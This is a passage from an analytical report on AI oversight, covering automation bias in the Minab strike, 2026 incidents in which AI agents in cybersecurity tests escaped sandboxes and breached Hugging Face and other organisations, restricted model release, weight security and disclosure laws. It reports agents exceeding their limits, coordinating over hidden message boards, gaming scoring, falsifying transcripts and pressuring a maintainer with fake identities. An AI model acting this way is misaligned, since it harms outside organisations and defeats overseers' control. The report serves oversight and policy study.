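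Cutting a reviewer's load from 1,000 requests to 100 in an eight-hour day raises the time for each from 29 seconds to nearly five minutes. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green blaming tight schedules and heavy caseloads for poor oversight. The pathology experiment only partly supports this. Time pressure didn't make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did. The usual way to reduce the load is to have people watch for exceptions or review overall results, as graded approval schemes do for low-risk actions. However, they may then notice a particular harm only after it has happened.

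There is less evidence on authority. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that supervisors must know which decisions are theirs, however confidently an AI offers to make them. People probably refuse more readily when they can't lose their job for it, but the experiments above didn't vary that risk.

### The Minab school strike

The deadliest recent test of human approval came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, when missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The school had a website, and Just Security, citing satellite images, reports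 that between 2013 and 2016 the building gained a fence separating it from the base, three public entrances and a painted sports field.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces used Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 26 November, so explanations of why a school was on the target list still rely on unnamed officials and outside experts.

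According to each of those explanations, the military's record of the site was out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

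The accounts differ on how much the software contributed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the site and that some personnel trusted its recommendations too much. They also said that the software had cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites earlier sources who blamed human analysts and old target lists, and who said that AI might well have spotted the school. Automation bias has therefore been reported as a cause of the strike but not established.

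On either account, human approval failed because the reviewers apparently relied on the same record as the software, a problem that most laboratory studies don't test. Even a careful reviewer who checks a recommendation against the database it came from will find that they match. An internet search would have provided independent information.

Speed probably made such checks less likely. At 1,000 targets a day, ten teams working around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each. GZERO Media (2026), citing the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, which would leave the same teams less than three minutes. These figures may exaggerate the haste at Minab, because Albergotti's sources expected staff to have reviewed fixed sites in advance. It is unclear whether commanders used an optional procedure for checking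 the intelligence behind a target.

The law professor Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that putting a person in the loop is not a solution by itself. She cites the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people after the ship's computer displayed the plane as a fighter jet. The crew had data that contradicted the label, so independent information helps only if people have the time and inclination to use it. Crootof puts more weight on the institution around the operator. The Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and later eliminated their positions.

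US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Those checks will help most if they use sources outside the target database. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, because a military that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

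## Reports of AI agents leaving their test environments in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, reported that AI agents they were testing had acted against real companies and people. All three were running cybersecurity tests, in which an agent tries to break into a simulated computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Developers use these tests to measure how much a model could help a hacker do harm and to decide which safeguards it needs. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model for hacking, because the filters would hide what it can do. They then rely on the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent runs, to protect everyone else.

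### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious breach happened in July, while OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that it never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could get software packages from a service inside OpenAI's network that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the service and also used the service to exchange messages.

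Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained four private code repositories, production credentials and some internal data. Along the way they misused an account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

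OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this. Agents first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May, and around that time an internal team noticed both the access and the messages. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took the service offline, closed the known gaps and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. The managers handling the July incident had not understood how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen the messages in May.

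Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post that relays the company's own timeline. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert only on 19 July, when agents were breaking into its research network. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, realised the two companies were probably investigating the same intruder, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public a day later.

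OpenAI stopped the tests, removed the package service from its research sandboxes and had halted all training and use of the research model by 25 July. It now monitors the written reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or tests, and has tightened its rules on when staff must pause a run. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident to recognise this kind of behaviour. Before the incident, it had similar monitoring on much of its other work, but not on these tests.

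### How many agents took part, and why

The best count comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Axios reports in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that thousands of agents collaborated. That is too high for the main message board, but the agents also used smaller boards that the researchers' count leaves out.

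The attackers made up more than half of the agents on the board, but at most 7% of all those launched. Agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so these figures don't prove that contact with other agents caused the attack.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that nobody could complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version did not include this check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

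Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused to take part. OpenAI attributes some of this to training. One training run that contributed to the research model rewarded agents for searching for hidden files and testing the limits of their tools, and they did so increasingly often. The setting also mattered. In a later test, giving a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

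OpenAI chose which dates the outside investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although the researchers say they disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions. Their organisation, METR, took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The researchers had far more text than three people could read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. According to Axios, one of these agents had taken part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications made by the agents themselves.

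### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that its model Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Claude had been told that the test machines had no internet connection, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies the machines were connected, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

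In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran it, including one at a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application.

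The three models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on, dismissed it for poor reasons and never reconsidered. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by this, but points out that the three cases were not a controlled comparison.

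Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it started the search. It has promised to monitor transcripts continuously and to check outside test builders more strictly. It also suggests that telling Claude which systems were off limits might have prevented the incidents.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth case, which the search had also missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no others as serious.

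### The UK figure of 10 runs in 122

AISI's *Incident Report* confirms that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI designed the runs to compare a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models, not to measure how often agents misbehave. It calculated the figure while investigating what had gone wrong. No agent escaped from its sandbox. AISI had deliberately provided internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone.

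Nine of the ten runs in which an agent acted outside its limits involved Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. That was 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside its limits in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would act outside its limits if each run started afresh.

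In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. According to Out-Law, they briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cybersecurity agency, the same day. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It will also check that tasks can be solved in the intended way, because some agents had received faulty instructions that made this seem impossible.

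The delays varied from days to months.

| Who was affected | First unauthorised action against them | Tester noticed | Tester told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | By 11 July | 19 July | 20 July |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach |
| A fourth organisation in Anthropic's tests | January | August | By 9 September |
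| Outsiders in AISI's tests | 25 July at the earliest | 28 July | By 4 August, for GitHub, the platform hosting the project |

The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed the intrusions. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

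### Faulty tests or growing capability

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tracing an incident to a chain of causes, which can include the agent's training, the conditions it worked in and its own mistakes. All three contributed here. People disagree about which of them developers can fix, and whether fixing the test environment would be enough.

Anthropic calls its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. On this view, the models roughly followed their instructions in an environment that people had set up badly. Checking the connections, watching the runs and stating the limits clearly would prevent most repeats.

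Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers at OpenAI, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argued that developers can strengthen a sandbox, but in six months their agents will be much more capable and, if their motives are the same, will search just as hard for the remaining holes. She wants developers and governments to agree on minimum standards that would produce models with no motive to cheat, and to enforce those standards on everyone. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, she called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

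Anthropic's incidents fit the engineering explanation well, since a routine check of the connections would have revealed the problem. OpenAI's experience is better evidence for Cotra's view. Its engineers repaired the package service in early July, and agents found another way through within about a day of the restart. Engineers can also remove a service instead of repairing each flaw, as OpenAI later did in its research sandboxes, which leaves agents one fewer connection to exploit. However, some tests need agents to install software, and a model that can't may look less capable than it is.

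Cotra's argument is strongest on the harm that mistakes can cause. If someone accidentally leaves a connection open, a model too weak to use it does no harm, but a stronger one may break into a company. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It is less clear that such mistakes are inevitable, because better models also help defenders. OpenAI, for example, has begun using its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes.

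Faulty tests also can't explain why models behaved so differently in AISI's runs. To investigate, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built simulated copies of the original test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked people outside the task, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. Other developers' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

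These results weaken the defence that a model merely misunderstood its situation, but they don't rule it out. The people in these copies really were simulated, so a model that said so was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment. AISI (2026) now holds that alignment failures contributed to the incident and that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

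Developers also cannot count on newer models to behave better. Anthropic's newest model did, but AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Total control needs sandboxes that hold even when an agent tries hard to leave, so the engineering explanation is only partly reassuring. Anthropic's tests did not try out such a sandbox, because the connection was already open. OpenAI's tests did, and the sandbox failed, although it lacked monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere. The incidents therefore show that developers were confining agents badly in mid-2026, which is easier to correct than a limit on how well anyone could confine them.

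### What is missing from the count

Incident rates are hard to interpret even when a developer publishes how many runs were uneventful. Anthropic found four incidents in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million, while AISI found unauthorised action in about one run in twelve. The rates differ so much mainly because most of Anthropic's transcripts did not come from an agent with a hacking task and an open connection. The useful figure for confinement would be how often an agent leaves when it has a reason to and a possible way out, but nobody has published it.

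The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic found its own incidents only because it searched for them after OpenAI's announcement. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will therefore look worse than one that does neither. Wijk and colleagues say they knew while writing and editing their report that it might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in.

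Cheating that harms no outsider is much more common than these breaches. In July, AISI reported finding such cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. A count of break-ins would miss these cases, but they may be the best early sign of which agents would exploit a gap in a sandbox.

The cases are also weak evidence about ordinary use, because the testers had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Those logs would also have to include runs in which an agent found an opening and did not use it before anyone could calculate a failure rate.

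## The record of restricted release and graded permissions

Compartmentalised deployment is meant to limit the damage when an agent finds a gap. Its central rule, least privilege, comes from ordinary computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended giving every program and user only the access needed for the job. They also advised refusing anything not explicitly permitted, and splitting control of sensitive operations between two people so that one error or betrayal could not compromise them.

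A developer applies these rules first to its vetted customers, who never receive the weights and whose requests or accounts it can block. The same rules then apply to each agent a customer runs. An agent that handles invoices might read them and draft payments, using a password that expires at the end of the day, but have no access to the company's email. Any payment above a set amount would need a person's approval. Giving each agent its own password usually limits the damage from a mistake to that agent's job, whereas a mistake by an agent using a shared administrator's password can affect everything that password opens.

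These rules failed in the test incidents of 2026. AISI's agents had open internet access, although a list of approved sites might have been enough. OpenAI's agents could all reach the same package service.

Least privilege is hard to maintain because nobody knows in advance exactly what access a task will need. When an agent fails for lack of access, the quickest fix is to give it more, and staff seldom have a reason to remove it later. Human approval for risky actions helps, but supervisors make the errors found in experiments, and they are likely to read requests less carefully if an agent asks too often.

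### Many narrow services instead of one agent

The fullest design for compartmentalised AI is in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued that people want AI to do particular jobs, and that engineers can build a service for each, with a defined task and limited resources and time. To develop a drug, one service might propose molecules, another predict which are toxic and a third plan how to make them, while people choose among the results. None of the three would need information about the whole project or need to keep a record of it afterwards.

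Drexler called the complete collection "comprehensive AI services" because it would include services that develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do and speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Developers could test each service on its own task and have independently built services check one another's work. He thought people could prevent the services from colluding by building them differently from one another and giving them no shared memory.

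The main objection is that a general agent is more useful. The essayist Gwern Branwen had already made this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An agent acts faster because it doesn't wait for people, and it learns better because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. For example, an agent repairing a program can run it, read the error and try again. If a person had to carry each result between two services, at ten minutes per exchange, a hundred attempts would take nearly 17 hours. Companies that used agents would therefore tend to outcompete those that didn't.

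Drexler argued that very capable AI doesn't require a single agent with broad goals, though he didn't deny that people would build agents. Nothing since has refuted his argument, but his design poorly predicted what companies would sell. The leading developers build general models and then restrict them, which is weaker protection than building narrow ones. A general model that only has permission to translate may still be able to attack a network, which a narrow translation program can't do.

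### Utah's rules for an AI that prescribes

In October 2026, Utah began testing a set of permissions narrow enough to list in full. The company Nolla Health started a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne to adults who have not visited a doctor. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can select only from preapproved treatments. It can prescribe creams and other topical drugs but no pills. Patients who need anything else, or who don't improve, go to a clinician, the company's medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

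Supervision loosens in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every prescription after the AI has issued it | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample, plus every side effect or referral | Until the pilot ends on 5 October 2027 |

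Accounts differ on how often physicians check the AI's prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as promising reviews at least weekly, then reviews of a 10% sample each month. It also says two physicians must independently approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

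The agreement target is a fairly good test if the company counts one prescription for each of the first 100 patients. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. An AI with a true agreement rate of 96% would reach the target about 79% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% about 6% of the time.

Meeting the safety target is much weaker evidence. Even if 3% of patients had serious reactions, a group of 100 would have none about one time in twenty. Similarly, 600 patients without a serious reaction would not rule out a true rate of 0.5%. That may be good enough for acne creams, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in 500.

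By the third stage, sampling alone would miss many errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. A 10% sample would contain one of the ten on average, and about 35% of the time it would contain none. Safety then depends largely on patients reporting problems, which is reasonable when they can see the harm, as with a rash.

The state can also end such an agreement at any time, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* (a "sandbox" is a temporary waiver of rules). The state receives monthly reports, but the company compiles them. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive only its own laws, so the pilot may still need approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration.

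An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has been more contentious. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board sent officials a letter urging them to suspend it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). After about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a clinician must authorise every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that the office lacked robust evidence of benefits. At least in that case, officials did not drop human approval before they had the evidence, despite the early schedule.

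A general agent is harder to govern this way because nobody can list every action it might need to take. Developers could still copy the stages by letting an agent act alone on one kind of task only after people have approved a set number of its decisions on that task. But an agent that behaves well while people check every action might not do so once they stop. This is a much smaller worry with an AI that chooses among acne creams.

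### Frontier models for selected users

Developers of frontier models have mostly restricted who may use them. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic released a successor to the public two months later, with strong safeguards. The restriction on Mythos Preview may not have held completely. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised people had used the model through one of Anthropic's suppliers, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

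OpenAI planned to restrict some of a model's abilities instead of the whole model. In August it slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. By September it had concluded that Astra did reach its "critical" threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It still planned to release Astra broadly, but to offer the model's strongest cyber capabilities only to trusted testers at first.

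The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an index of model capability on 28 October, while only selected users could try it. Companies also limit access when they are short of computing power or still fixing faults, so a limited launch doesn't prove that a developer considers a model dangerous.

OpenAI went further and cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Vetting customers would not have solved that problem, because it guards against human misuse and does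 little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a stronger model.

These decisions are good evidence that developers will sometimes give up sales for safety. Two of them did so while preparing to sell shares to the public. The decisions don't show how much harm the restrictions prevented. The delays were short, and each company decided for itself when to end them.

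### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with fewer. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

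AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to voluntarily let the government examine such models for up to a month before release.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the controls to work by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, blocking Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though it says government researchers also judged its safeguards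 extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations that, according to GovConWire, operate or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

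A government that suspects a danger it can't yet measure has some reason to block access first, because it can reverse a mistaken block. But this order required Anthropic to separate users in a way its service couldn't, so a restriction on some people became a shutdown for everyone. If governments want to divide access by nationality or profession, developers will need to verify users' details before an emergency.

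Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. It argued that if a single narrow bypass justified a recall, developers could release almost nothing, because none can prevent every bypass. It has since proposed judging a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find the technique. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. Investors and executives also wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), although the AI entrepreneur Siméon Campos warned that developers might "game" the tests such rules relied on.

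### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can withhold a model from customers and still use it internally. In August, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that it had no plans to offer outside the company. Staff were using it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

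Three months later, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

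Anthropic's reply is correct if the danger comes from the model itself. OpenAI kept its research model from customers, but that did not protect Hugging Face. A model that its developer uses internally may have access to the company's code and computing power, and perhaps to the software that monitors the model. It may also write code or training data for the next model and so pass on its faults.

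Using a model only inside the company keeps it away from malicious customers, and it makes shutdown easier because no hospital or bank depends on the service. But outsiders have less chance to notice problems, and the company gains an advantage that others can't easily measure. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) raises both concerns and argues that internal deployment needs its own oversight. Least privilege would be a sensible start: an internal agent would get only the access to weights and monitoring software that its task requires.

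### Stolen weights

Every form of restricted release depends on who holds the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and much of the difference between them comes from filters that run alongside it. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without those filters.

Sharing a model's weights only with approved users still risks a leak. In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly (Vincent, 2023, *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, The Verge). Developers who offer only a monitored service avoid this risk, but they still have to protect their own copy of the weights.

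The usual standard for securing model weights comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers who spend modest effort on a target, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 most operations by leading state agencies. Level 5 should withstand those agencies' highest-priority operations, and the researchers thought no developer could yet reach it. Among other measures, they recommended keeping the weights in few places, limiting how many people can reach them and hiring outsiders to test the defences.

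Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, with more than 100 measures aimed mainly at skilled attackers who don't work for a state. One of these limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. For example, copying a one-terabyte model at one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days, which gives staff time to notice. Such limits suit weights well because the files are enormous, while the answers customers need are small.

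### Learning from a model's answers

A competitor may not need a model's weights to imitate it. In distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), engineers put many questions to a stronger model, record its answers, and train a weaker model to give similar ones. Developers use the technique to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a rival with access to the service can use it too.

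In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 per account, which an ordinary business might reach, so a cap on each account would not have stopped them. A developer can look for patterns across accounts and close those it suspects, but it can't withhold answers from paying customers. Limiting a model to 50 known organisations makes distillation much harder, but it also gives up most of the model's benefits.

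Distillation helps a rival catch up faster, but it doesn't copy a model exactly. The rival still needs a capable model to train and the computing power to train it, and the result may be weaker on problems that the recorded answers didn't cover.

### How long a restriction can last

Restricted release limits access to an ability only temporarily, because developers of open-weight models eventually reach it too. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimates differ partly because they cover different sets of models. Both compare released models, so the lag behind companies' internal models is longer.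 Test scores may also overstate the abilities of a model whose developers trained it with those tests in mind.

The June dispute is a small example of this diffusion. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5, came from Moonshot, a company known for its open-weight models. An American export order can't recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Axios notes that companies selling closed models would benefit from more scrutiny of open ones, and researchers and start-ups argue that broad access is essential for competition and science. Both objections should be taken seriously, especially for models that add little to what attackers can already do.

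If the lag is between three and seven months, a restriction gives defenders about that long to prepare. So far they have been slow to fix flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. The firm found 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. Many of those maintainers are volunteers, and giving them money and staff might improve security more than restricting the model for another month.

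## The record of disclosure, audit and inspection laws

When a developer restricts a model, outsiders usually have to rely on the company's own account of what the model can do. To control it, a regulator needs to know that the model exists, what it can do, who can access its weights, how the developer protects it and what has already gone wrong. The regulator needs the same information about models that are never released outside the company, since those are often the most capable.

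In July, soon after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know how hard the sandbox had been to leave, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether it had seen similar incidents before. The public learned of May's warning signs only because OpenAI later chose to publish a detailed account.

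A law can place four kinds of duty on a developer, which differ mainly in who does the checking.

| Duty | Who checks the developer | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | The public and the regulator, by comparing the company's conduct with its plan | The company writes a vague or weak plan |
| Report incidents | The regulator, once the company decides that an incident counts | The company misses the incident or considers it minor |
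| Admit auditors or inspectors | Outside experts or officials | The auditors depend on the company for pay or access |
| Get approval before training or release | The regulator, which can refuse | The regulator can't measure the danger, or takes too long |

Only an approval rule requires an outsider's consent before a developer goes ahead. The main European and American rules of 2026 rely on plans, reports and inspections instead.

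### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act combines incident reports with inspection and large fines. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Every company that offers one in the EU must document it, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The Act adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has such risk. According to the text reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from cyberattack and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that entered the market on or after that date, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them for another year, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI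 Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. A later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk uses of AI but did not change this timetable.

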